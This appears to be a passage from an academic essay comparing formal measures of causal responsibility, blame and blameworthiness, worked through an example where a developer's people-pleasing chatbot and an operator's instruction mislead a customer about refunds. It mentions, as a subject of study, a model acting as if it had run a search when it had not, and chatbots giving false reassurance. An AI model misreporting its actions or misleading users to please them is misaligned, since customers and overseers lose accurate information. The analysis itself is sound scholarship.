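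Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply required beliefs to an AI that decides cases itself when confident and refers the rest to a human reviewer. If the AI wrongly decides a case that the human would also have got wrong, referring it would not have changed the outcome. They still hold the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible, because an AI should always consider that a human might do better. Similarly, under degree of blame, the AI can bear blame even if it had no effect on the outcome, like the marksman who fires a blank, because it should have given some probability to having one.

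Hindsight can raise or lower blame. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Glenn falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will make the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/10. If Glenn catches a cold, it rises to 1/3, because a third of the people who would catch a cold after the spraying would have stayed well without it.

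The developer's blame can change as it learns more. Suppose it began with q = 0.1 and considered the two structures equally likely, so its blame was 0.525. It then learns that the customer was misled. This was much more likely in the either-enough case than in the both-needed case, so its blame rises to about 0.95. When it reads the operator's instruction, the two structures become equally likely again and its blame falls to 0.75. If it also learned which structure was correct, its blame would equal its degree of responsibility, as happens when a marksman finds out who had the live bullet. Hindsight helps establish what happened, but the more complete it is, the less it reflects what the developer could have known when it still had a choice.

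Halpern suggests assessing intent by what an agent actually believed, and liability by what it was required to believe. He points out that companies sometimes delete emails to hide what they knew. A test based on required beliefs is less vulnerable to this, but someone has to decide what a careful company would have believed.

### Foreseeing a kind of conversation

Developers rarely foresee a particular conversation. The developer in the refund example could expect some operators to tell their chatbots to reassure people and some customers to ask about refunds, but it did not know about this customer or her ticket.

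*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes the probability that one query produces a given behaviour from the probability that at least one of many queries does. If query i has probability pᵢ, the second probability is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π is the product over all queries. For example, if each of a million conversations has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misleading a customer about a refund, the chance that at least one does is about 99.995%.

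The developer's blame depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. In the both-needed case, its blame for the false belief of one customer picked in advance is 0.00001, while its blame for the fact that somebody was misled is 0.99995. Judging by the first figure would excuse almost anyone, since any event is improbable if described in enough detail. Using the second is unfair to the developer compared with the operators. Suppose ten operators each issue the instruction and each mislead one customer. Different training would have prevented all ten false beliefs, so the training has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the fact that somebody was misled. Each operator's instruction has a degree of only 1/10, because changing it would prevent that outcome only if the other nine had also changed.

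It works better to keep this customer's false belief as the outcome and take the kind of conversation as given. The customer's question and the fare rules then belong to the background, as F = 1 does in the calculations above. The developer is uncertain about what the operator will do, and q is the share of such operators who issue the instruction. A developer can estimate that share without knowing which operators they are. The instruction must stay uncertain, because treating it as given would set q to 1 and make the degree of blame equal the degree of responsibility. The developer's blame is therefore best judged by the beliefs it should have about kinds of conversation, since this doesn't require knowledge of an individual customer and a company can't reduce its blame by failing to investigate.

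Whether it is fair to require such beliefs depends on whether developers can form them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method at OpenAI that takes conversations with an earlier model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. Using about 1.3 million conversations, they predicted rates that were generally within a factor of two to five of those seen after release. For GPT-5.4, predictions made without looking at the results were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. This makes the requirement easier to defend, because a developer that runs no simulation can still base its beliefs on the previous model's rates.

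The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. In the both-needed case, where blame is proportional to q, an underestimate of that size would make the developer's blame about 21 times too low. The forecasts also exclude traffic from business accounts and from the programming interface through which companies build their own chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how operators' instructions affect the model. A developer could therefore be expected to know how often its model misleads people in ordinary chats and still have little basis for estimating q.

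People may also judge blame by whether a general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the developer had ignored test results showing that the AI could do this, and in the other it had never run the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causality and blame in both versions, although the user's instructions also differed. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have considered whether the developer should have anticipated some form of harm, rather than this particular hack.

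## Blameworthiness and cost

The degrees of responsibility and blame do not depend on how hard it would have been to act differently. A developer that could have corrected the model's tendency to please with an afternoon's work gets the same scores as one that would have had to abandon the product to correct it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness takes this difficulty into account by comparing what an agent did with each available alternative.

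### The definition

Suppose an agent did a but could have done a′, and φ is a bad outcome. The drop in probability that a′ would have brought is

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

where the probabilities come from an epistemic state held before acting. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

The extra cost is the cost of a′ minus the cost of a, or 0 if a′ costs no more than a. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of this product over all available alternatives.

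The balance parameter N must be greater than the cost of every available action, so cost can reduce blameworthiness but never remove it. A larger N makes this reduction smaller. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Acting would have lowered the probability of Tom's death by 1, the largest possible drop. If the cost of Bob's life is 95, his blameworthiness is 0.05 when N is 100 and about 0.99 when N is 10,000.

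An alternative action makes an agent blameworthy for an outcome only if it would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it would not help five of them, but would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it costs nothing, 0.8 for the sixth. Likewise, a developer is not blameworthy for the customer's false belief just because it could have made its model less rude, if that change would not have made the model more accurate about refunds.

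To measure cost, the modeller chooses action-cost variables, which describe burdensome features of an action, such as difficulty, danger or emotional upheaval. An action's cost is the utility the agent would expect to lose if these variables took the values the action gives them and nothing else about the action mattered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require every chosen variable to be a burden, so that no hidden benefit offsets the costs. The choice of variables is otherwise partly up to the modeller.

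For the developer, the variables might be engineers' time and a delayed launch. The operator's are harder to choose. Some customers book only because they think they can get their money back, so the operator would lose those bookings if it used a neutral instruction. If the lost bookings count as an action cost, the operator becomes less blameworthy for misleading customers because misleading them is profitable.

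### Comparison with degree of blame

Degree of blame is an average of an event's degree of responsibility, so calculating it requires a definition of actual cause. Blameworthiness, however, depends only on the probability of the outcome under each action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and intention as separate components of moral responsibility.

Blameworthiness and degree of blame sometimes agree. Let q again be the developer's probability that the operator will give the instruction, and suppose that training the model differently would have cost nothing extra. In the both-needed case, different training would have lowered the probability of the false belief from q to 0, so the developer's blameworthiness is q, the same as its degree of blame. In the either-enough case, different training would have lowered the probability from 1 to q, so the developer's blameworthiness is 1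 − q, while its degree of blame is 1 − q/2.

The override case also gives 1 − q, because the statement appears under the same combinations of training and instruction. Blameworthiness therefore cannot distinguish a contribution that produced the statement from an unused backup.

### The refund example with costs

Suppose releasing the model as is gives a 0.30 chance of the false belief. The developer could first fix the model's tendency to please, which would lower the chance to 0.05 at an extra cost of 40, or withhold the model, which would lower it to 0 at an extra cost of 90. The operator's reassuring instruction also gives a 0.30 chance, and a neutral one would lower it to 0.10 at an extra cost of 10.

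With N = 100, the developer scores 0.25 × 60/100 = 0.15 relative to fixing the model and 0.30 × 10/100 = 0.03 relative to withholding it, so its blameworthiness is 0.15. The operator's is 0.20 × 90/100 = 0.18. With N = 1000, the developer scores 0.24 relative to fixing the model and 0.273 relative to withholding it, so its blameworthiness is 0.273. The operator's is 0.198.

| N | Developer | Alternative that sets the developer's score | Operator |
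|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | fixing | 0.18 |
| 160 | 0.1875 | fixing | 0.1875 |
| 340 | 0.221 | fixing or withholding | 0.194 |
| 1000 | 0.273 | withholding | 0.198 |
| no limit | 0.30 | withholding | 0.20 |

The operator is more blameworthy if N is below 160, and the developer is more blameworthy if N is above 160. The theory leaves the choice of N to the judge. It isn't clear that the same N should apply to both companies, since each company's costs come from its own utility function. A company that minds losing money more has higher costs and is therefore less blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the judge replace an agent's careless probabilities with the ones it should have had, and utilities seem to need a similar correction.

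The scores also depend on which costs are counted. If lost bookings raise the cost of the neutral instruction from 10 to 40, the operator's score at N = 100 falls from 0.18 to 0.12, below the developer's. The scores depend on which alternatives are considered, too. Suppose the operator could have had its staff answer all questions about refunds, which would have lowered the chance of a false belief to 0 at an extra cost of 60. At N = 1000, including this alternative raises the operator's score to 0.282, above the developer's.

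An absurd alternative can also have a large effect, because N has to exceed the cost of every available action. Suppose the developer could have closed down its whole business, at a cost of 900. Nobody would expect it to, but including the option means N must be above 900. The cost of withholding the model is then small relative to N, and the developer's score is at least 0.27. If the same N applies to the operator, adding this option is enough to make the developer more blameworthy than the operator.

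Blameworthiness is also a poor guide to what the developer should do. At N = 100, releasing the model as it is scores 0.15, fixing it first scores 0.025 (because withholding it would have been safer), and withholding it scores 0. The safest available action always scores 0, regardless of its cost or how useful the product would have been.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin replace the fraction containing N with a discount that depends on the two expected costs, but they do not specify the function. In one of their case studies, a weaker image classifier diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and referred uncertain cases to a stronger one, which stood in for a doctor. This system scored 0.831 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.896 when the stronger classifier handled every case. They treat the difference as the system's blameworthiness, with no discount for the work it saved. The judge therefore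 still has to decide how much cost should reduce blame.

### When both companies score zero

In the either-enough case, suppose the developer is certain that the operator will give the instruction, and the operator is certain that the model is prone to please. If the developer fixed the model, the instruction would still produce the false statement. The probability of the false belief is therefore 1 whatever the developer does, so δ is 0 and the developer's blameworthiness is 0 for any cost of the fix and any value of N. The operator's blameworthiness is 0 by the same reasoning.

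Neither company is blameworthy at all, even though both knew that the customer would be misled and both contributed to it. The chatbot's statement can still be blamed, because a true answer would not have misled her. That would leave the AI as the only blameworthy party, if an AI can be a party and if its training has not given it costs that excuse what it said.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a single person's blameworthiness is 0 for an outcome that was certain to happen anyway. They discuss an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a man named Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, and the probabilities used to judge Jones reflect this, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he meant to kill. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army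 would install regardless, but add that nobody can really be certain the army would succeed.

This defence doesn't help much with the two companies. If each is 99% sure of the other, each scores at most 0.01, which is hardly better than 0. And while the voter's excuse depends on the army, which has no such excuse itself, the developer's and operator's excuses depend on each other.

One response is to assign blame to the companies as a group and then divide it among them, as *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) does. Another is to hold each company responsible as a cause of the false belief, even if the company could not have prevented it.

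### Braham and van Hees

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe two snipers who both shoot a victim. The second was going to shoot regardless of what the first did. Braham and van Hees hold the first sniper responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death, even though he could not have saved the victim.

They use the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from Hart and Honoré's work, to decide who was a cause. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two could have managed it. No single walker was necessary for the rescue, but any two were enough together and neither of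 those two would have been enough alone, so all three were causes.

Under this test, both the trained tendency and the instruction are causes in the either-enough case. Each is a sufficient set by itself, and the set is no longer sufficient once we remove it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) still starts from this test, then divides responsibility with the Shapley value.

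Braham and van Hees then define an action's avoidance potential as the number of feasible combinations of other agents' actions in which the action would not be a cause of the outcome. An agent is responsible if its action was a cause and an acceptable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. In the either-enough case, releasing a model prone to please is a cause of the false belief whatever the operator does, so its avoidance potential is 0. Releasing a fixed model would never be a cause, so the developer is responsible, as is the operator.

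Whether an alternative is "acceptable" depends on its cost. A driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the carjacker uses it, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. Similarly, someone could reasonably be expected to forgo a pleasure trip in a gas-guzzling car, but not to forgo driving a woman in labour to hospital. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open which alternatives are acceptable.

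This is a threshold, whereas N lets cost reduce blame gradually. The threshold would rule out absurd options such as closing the whole business, but it can affect the result as much as N does. If a judge could require either company to bear an extra cost of at most 50, both the developer and the operator would have an acceptable alternative. If the limit was 30, only the operator would, and the developer would not be responsible at all.

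The account also cannot distinguish the either-enough case from the override case. Braham and van Hees describe situations as games, in which the players' choices lead directly to outcomes, and the two cases are the same game. The account therefore counts both companies as causes even when the trained tendency was only a backup. Braham and van Hees acknowledge a similar problem with an assassin who plans to shoot only if nobody has poisoned the victim. If someone has, the assassin never fires, but the test still counts his plan as a cause of the death.

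### Beckers's definition

Beckers moves this approach into structural causal models. In his schema, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over its action. For an AI system, he counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program.
- Causal: the action caused the outcome.
- Epistemic: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

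The last condition is circular as it stands because it mentions responsibility. Theories differ in how they specify this condition and in what counts as a cause.

For the causal condition, Beckers applies the NESS test one step at a time. In the override case, the instruction is enough to set OI to 1, OI = 1 is enough for the false statement, and the statement is enough for the false belief, so the instruction is a cause of the false belief. No such chain starts from the trained tendency, because OT stays at 0.

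If chains alone determine what is a cause, however, too many things count as causes. Suppose the operator had given no instruction. The trained tendency would then have produced the statement, but only because no instruction overrode it. The absence of the instruction would be a necessary element of the set that activated the tendency, and would count as a cause of the customer's false belief.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) therefore adds the condition that an action is a cause only if some alternative would not have led to the same outcome along the same chain or part of it. The actual instruction meets this condition, because without it the statement would have come about through OT, which is not on the instruction's chain. The absence of an instruction does not, because its chain runs through OI and then OT, and giving the instruction would have led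 to the same statement through OI, which is part of that chain.

In the refund example, this test gives the same results as the 2001 form of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The training and the instruction are each causes in the both-needed and either-enough cases, but only the instruction is a cause in the override case.

Beckers prefers his test to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition partly because of an example by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough. The modified definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the death depends on his choice alone. It would likewise not count the operator as a cause if the operator had written its instruction only because of how the developer had trained the model. Beckers's test counts the other gang members and the operator as causes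 too.

### Making an outcome likelier, and causing it

Beckers uses his bomb example to argue against Braham and van Hees's version of the epistemic condition, which he reads as requiring agents to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. The assassin who turns on his switch makes the explosion certain, but also makes it less likely that his choice will be a cause of it. If the other assassin then leaves his switch off, the bomb explodes only because of the first assassin. The first assassin is plainly responsible, but the condition would excuse him because he minimised the probability of causing the explosion.

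The objection depends on including the detonators in the model. In the kind of game Braham and van Hees use, the bomb simply explodes if either switch is on. Turning on a switch is then always a cause of the explosion and leaving it off never is, so they would hold the assassin responsible. Their rule fails in this example only when combined with a more detailed account of causes. But the override case needs such an account, so they can't avoid the problem by keeping their games simple.

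In Beckers's own version, which puts the probability of the outcome first, an agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if it had an alternative that, by its own beliefs, met either of these conditions:

1. The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

The first clause is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test without costs, and it makes the assassin responsible. The second clause covers the two companies that were certain of each other. Fixing the model would not have made the false belief less likely, but it would have lowered the probability that the developer's choice caused that belief from 1 to 0. The developer is therefore responsible, and the operator is responsible by the same argument. Beckers introduced this clause because he found it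 unacceptable for nobody to be responsible in such a case.

Under the second clause, a developer that pays to fix its model avoids responsibility even if the operator is certain to give the instruction, in which case the fix alone doesn't help the customer. One could object that this only rewards a company for not being involved, but if both companies remove their contributions for this reason, the customer gets the right answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives neither company a reason to change.

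### The degree formula and alpha

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is different from Chockler and Halpern's. It is 0 if the agent is not responsible. Otherwise it is

[Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ)),

where a″ is the best alternative: of the actions that make the outcome least likely, the one least likely to cause it. The first part is the drop in probability that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. The second is the drop in the probability of being a cause, and α sets how much it counts.

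In the either-enough case, when each company is certain that the other will contribute, the first part is 0 and the second is α × (1 − 0), so each company's degree is α. The table compares the three measures with the same certainty about the other company. It leaves out costs and uses the modified version of the degree of responsibility for blame.

| | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
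|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed, each company | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |
| Either-enough, each company | 1/2 | 0 | α |
| Override, developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override, operator | 1/2 | 0 | α |

One objection is that α is as arbitrary as N, since Beckers gives neither a value nor a range for it. In the case his second clause is meant to solve, each company's degree of responsibility is just α, so a judge who set α to 0.001 would again assign almost no responsibility to anyone. The degree can also exceed 1 if α is above 0, so it isn't obvious what a given score means.

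Still, α causes fewer problems than N. The two clauses determine whether a company is responsible at all before α is applied. N can't change that either, since no value of N gives the two companies a score above 0. α also doesn't affect the ranking if both companies know which of the three cases they are in. Let p be the operator's probability that the model is prone to please. In the either-enough case, the developer's degree is 1 − q + α and the operator's is 1 − p + α. In the both-needed case, they are q(1 + α) and p(1 + α). The ranking depends only on p and q in both cases. In the override case, only the operator is responsible.

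The ranking can change if the companies have different beliefs about how the chatbot works. Suppose the developer believes that both contributions are needed and gives the instruction a probability of 0.6, while the operator believes that either is enough and gives the trained tendency a probability of 0.5. The developer's degree is then 0.6 + 0.6α and the operator's is 0.5 + α, so the developer's is higher when α is below 0.25 and lower when α is above 0.25.

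α is also easier to choose than N, which only makes sense relative to an agent's units of utility and may need to change with the situation. α weighs one difference in probability against another, so it means the same thing in every case, and a judge could set it using an example where opinions are firm. Someone who thinks that a sniper whose shot was certainly redundant is half as responsible as one whose shot was certainly decisive needs α/(1 + α) to be 1/2, which makes α equal to 1 and matches the ratio of Chockler and Halpern's 1/2 and 1. The two measures differ when there are more snipers. If three fire and any one bullet would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's degree falls to 1/3 each, while Beckers's stays at α.

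However, α cannot replace N, because Beckers's degree does not depend on cost. Beckers holds that responsibility should be established before blame, and leaves costs to a later theory of blame. A judge who wanted to excuse expensive alternatives without excusing both companies would need both parameters. For example, suppose the two companies are certain of each other, and that removing the trained tendency would have cost the developer an extra 40, while dropping the instruction would have cost the operator an extra 10. Applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount with N = 100 to Beckers's degree would give the developer 0.6α and the operator 0.9α.

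## Group blameworthiness and how it is divided

In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of the fishermen overfish this year. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and all hundred do. One fisherman's restraint would have saved the fish only if exactly nine others had overfished. Even if he had thought each of the others only 50% likely to overfish, the probability of exactly nine doing so would have been about 3 in a billion billion. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is therefore almost 0, and so is the sum of all hundred scores.

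*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for outcomes that break a rule when no individual is responsible for breaking it. Such a gap occurs in the either-enough case, where the developer and the operator each score 0 because each is certain of what the other will do. Friedenberg and Halpern address this by assigning blame to the group first and then dividing it among the members.

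### What the group could have done

A single agent is blameworthy because it had a better action available. For a group, someone has to get the members to act together, which can be expensive. The fishermen might have lobbied for legal limits on catches, or installed sensors to monitor what everyone took. A causal model of every such scheme would be enormous, so Friedenberg and Halpern leave the schemes out and keep only their results. They compare the probabilities as things stood, Pr₁, with the probabilities that the group could have brought about by coordinating, Pr₂. The blameworthiness of a group G for an outcome φ is the highest value of

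max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) × (N − extra cost to G) / N

over all the alternatives that G could have brought about at a finite cost. The cost covers the coordination itself, such as buying the sensors, and whatever the members then do.

Whether the fishermen would have wanted to lobby is irrelevant. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordination would have been so difficult that even the whole group has a blameworthiness score near 0. If a fine for overfishing would have been easy to impose and effective, the group is very blameworthy. The difficulty can also differ between groups, since a few powerful fishermen might be able to impose a fine that the others could not.

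Friedenberg and Halpern require a group to be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group inside it, because the smaller group could have acted in the same way as part of the larger one. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) objects to logics of action in which every larger group also does whatever a smaller group inside it does, and equally to logics in which no larger group does. Friedenberg and Halpern's requirement, however, does not make individuals blameworthy by association. If we add a passer-by who could not have helped, the group's degree of blameworthiness stays the same, and the rule for dividing it assigns none to the passer-by.

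### Three axioms and one rule

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing the blame.

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the members does not change anyone's share.
- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as it does in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

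Efficiency applies only to the full group. Ten fishermen who could have prevented nothing by themselves may have a group score of 0, even though each has a share of what all hundred could have prevented.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. To calculate it, imagine the members joining the group one at a time. Each is charged with the amount by which its arrival raises the group's blameworthiness, and its share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. As a formula, member j's share is

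Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum runs over all groups G that contain j, |G| is the number of members in G, n is the number in the full group, and gb is group blameworthiness.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply this to a committee of seven, which needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone wants the bill to pass, but some members would benefit from voting no if it passes anyway. Five vote no and the bill fails. The first of these five had believed that each of the other six members had a 60% chance of voting yes. She had also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would raise everyone else's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

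If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have been 0.453 higher. The reported figures imply that N is 5,000, so the cost of 700 reduces the 0.453 to a group blameworthiness of 0.390. The first member's share is 0.073. A second member has the same beliefs, except that she believes changing her vote would have cost only 500, and her share is 0.120. The group's total is still 0.390, because its best option was for everyone to apply pressure without her changing her vote. In smaller groups, pressure achieves less and the best option is for her to change her vote, so the lower cost of doing so raises her share.

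A third member thought pressure would be less effective, adding only 3n points. This lowers the group's score to 0.317 but raises her own share to 0.079, because her own actions matter more when the group can do less together.

### Dividing the blame for the false belief

Suppose the customer is certain to end up with the false belief unless someone acts differently, and N = 100. In the either-enough case, neither company can prevent this alone. If they could have prevented it together at a cost of 20, their blameworthiness as a pair is 0.8. Whichever company joins second adds the whole 0.8, so each gets 0.4, and neither is excused by the other's conduct.

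In the both-needed case, either company alone could have prevented the false belief, the developer at a cost of 40 and the operator at a cost of 10. The developer's blameworthiness is 0.6 and the operator's is 0.9. The pair's is also 0.9, because its lowest-cost option is to drop the instruction. The developer adds 0.6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.3. The operator adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6.

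If the costs are the same, the override case again gives the same result as the either-enough case, so the developer gets 0.4 for a tendency that never took effect. Blameworthiness leaves out information about causes, and dividing a group's blame does not restore it.

### Counting the AI as a member

Now suppose the AI could have declined to answer and pointed the customer to the fare rules, at a cost of 5. If it counts as a member, the groups in the both-needed case have these scores:

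| Group | Cheapest prevention | Cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | different training | 40 | 0.60 |
| Operator | no instruction | 10 | 0.90 |
| AI | declining | 5 | 0.95 |
| Developer and operator | no instruction | 10 | 0.90 |
| Any larger group with the AI | declining | 5 | 0.95 |

Three members can join the group in six orders. The developer adds blameworthiness only in the two orders where it joins first, 0.6 each time, so its share is 2 × 0.6 / 6 = 0.2. The operator adds 0.9 in each of the two orders where it joins first, and 0.3 when it joins after the developer and before the AI, so its share is (2 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.35. The AI gets the remaining 0.4.

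| | Developer | Operator | AI | Two companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed, AI not counted | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.9 |
| Both-needed, AI counted | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Either-enough, AI not counted | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| Either-enough, AI counted | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.683 | 0.267 |

Counting the AI as a member of the group reduces the blame assigned to the people who built and deployed it, even though their actions are the same. In the either-enough case, the companies lose two thirds of their blame. The group's total blame hardly grows, because the AI is only slightly better at preventing the outcome than the other members were. Efficiency requires the members' shares to add up to that total, so most of the AI's share has to come from theirs.

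The shares also depend on which party is given the option of making the chatbot decline. Suppose the AI is not a member, but the operator could have installed a filter that made the chatbot decline, at the same cost of 5. In the either-enough case, the operator's share is then 0.95 and the developer's is 0. If only the developer could have trained the model to decline, these figures swap, and if either could have arranged it, each gets 0.475. The operator's share can therefore move from 0.133 to 0.95 depending on which party the modeller assigns this one precaution to. The formula does not determine which party that should be, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could have declined unless someone had made it able to.

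The customer could just as easily be a member of the group. If she could have checked the fare rules herself at a cost of 5, she would take the AI's place in the calculation and get 0.683 of the blame for having been misled. So being able to prevent harm at low cost can't be enough to make someone a member.

### Objections to the axioms

Efficiency assumes that a group's blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a 1968 argument against this by the philosopher David Cooper. A stew tastes delicious because of how its ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of the flavour comes from the carrots. Similarly, Cooper argued, a group may be to blame for something without any member having a definite share.

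This objection is strongest in the either-enough case. The pair has a score of 0.8, but each company alone has a score of 0. We can't tell from those scores how much each company contributed, so the blame is split evenly because nothing distinguishes them. In the both-needed case, the companies' separate scores of 0.6 and 0.9 give us more basis for dividing the blame. Someone persuaded by Cooper could keep the group measure and refuse to divide it, but then neither company would have a score of its own to answer for, which is the gap the measure was meant to close.

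Efficiency also makes each member's share of the blame smaller as the group gets bigger. If the hundred fishermen were fully blameworthy as a group and all in the same position, each would get 0.01. That is far more than a value close to 0, but few people would say that someone who joins ninety-nine others in a killing is a hundredth as guilty as a lone killer. The law does not always divide liability this way either, since under joint and several liability one defendant may have to pay for all of the damage. Friedenberg and Halpern think that courts also consider factors other than blameworthiness in such cases.

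Under strong monotonicity, a member's share oddly depends only on what it adds to each group's score. Suppose that in the either-enough case, joint prevention would have cost 20, with the developer bearing 19 and the operator 1. Their shares are still 0.4 each, because only the joint cost affects any group's score. The axiom also excludes intentions and duties. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that courts consider how far each party departed from a legal norm, but leave this for later work.

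Qi, Schölkopf and Jin mention another objection, that the Shapley value may assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. Something similar happens in the refund example. If the operator built a review tool that would have cut its cost of prevention from 10 to 2, then failed to use it, its share of the blame in the both-needed case would rise from 0.6 to 0.68. This is partly reasonable, since ignoring a tool one already has is worse than not having one, but it gives a company a reason not to build the tool.

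We must also decide whose beliefs and costs to use, since it isn't clear what a group's beliefs would be. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe, and they treat costs the same way. If we judge each member by its own beliefs, the shares no longer add up to the group's blameworthiness. Suppose the developer thinks either contribution is enough and the operator thinks both are needed. Judged by their own beliefs, the developer's share is 0.4 and the operator's is 0.6. These add up to 1.0, which is more than the group's blameworthiness on either view. If we judge each company by the other's beliefs, the shares add up to only 0.7. Similarly, the shares of six of the committee's members, each judged by her own beliefs, add up to 0.487, while the group's total ranges from 0.157 to 0.560 depending on which member's beliefs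 we use.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) restates individual blameworthiness for games in which the causal model is common knowledge, so the question of whose beliefs to use does not arise. That assumption doesn't suit the refund example, in which the developer never saw the instruction and the operator knew little about the training. It seems better to judge both by the same beliefs, those a reasonable company would have had. The costs also need a common scale, because the cost of joint prevention is the developer's engineering time plus the operator's lost bookings.

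### Parties who act in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. In practice, developers retrain their models, operators revise their instructions after complaints, and a chatbot may answer many messages before it misleads anyone. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents who act repeatedly, each following a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The total blame is the difference between the best result the agents could have achieved together and the result expected from their actual policies. A group's score is the improvement it could have made if everyone else's policies had stayed the same, without counting any effort needed to coordinate.

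They want a method to be performance-monotonic, meaning that an agent's blame should not rise when it adopts a policy that improves the joint result and the other agents' policies stay the same. The Shapley value fails this test, and their proof uses a small game that translates easily into the refund example.

Suppose prevention costs nothing and all customers who ask about refunds are misled. In the both-needed case, either company could have prevented this alone, so each gets a blame of 0.5. The operator then replaces the model's answers about refunds with a fixed text that is correct for 45% of these customers. The training no longer affects the answers, so only the operator could have spared the other 55%. Its blame rises to 0.55, even though it has nearly halved the harm. In the original game, one agent's blame rises from 1 to 1.1 while the joint reward rises from 0 to 0.9.

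The increase creates a perverse incentive, although it could be defended on the grounds that the operator now has sole control over what customers read. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it can occur not only with the Shapley value but with any method that distributes all of the blame, treats equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to agents who could not have improved anything.

The Banzhaf index, another rule from game theory, also uses the amounts a member adds, but it gives every group of other members the same weight instead of averaging over orders of joining. It equals the Shapley value when there are two members, but with three or more its shares may add up to more or less than the group's total.

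Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative called average participation, which divides each possible group's score equally among those members who could make a difference to some group, then averages over all the groups. The table shows the results of the three methods for the either-enough case with the AI counted, where the group's blameworthiness is 0.95.

| | Developer | Operator | AI | Total |
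|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.683 | 0.95 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Average participation | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.317 | 0.657 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is to divide, and average participation leaves almost a third of it unassigned. If we leave the AI out, average participation gives each company only 0.133 instead of 0.4, because it averages the pair's 0.8 with two scores of 0. But it would lower the operator's blame from 0.5 to about 0.37 for its fixed text. In general, average participation guarantees that better performance won't increase an agent's blame, but only while the same agents can still make a difference.

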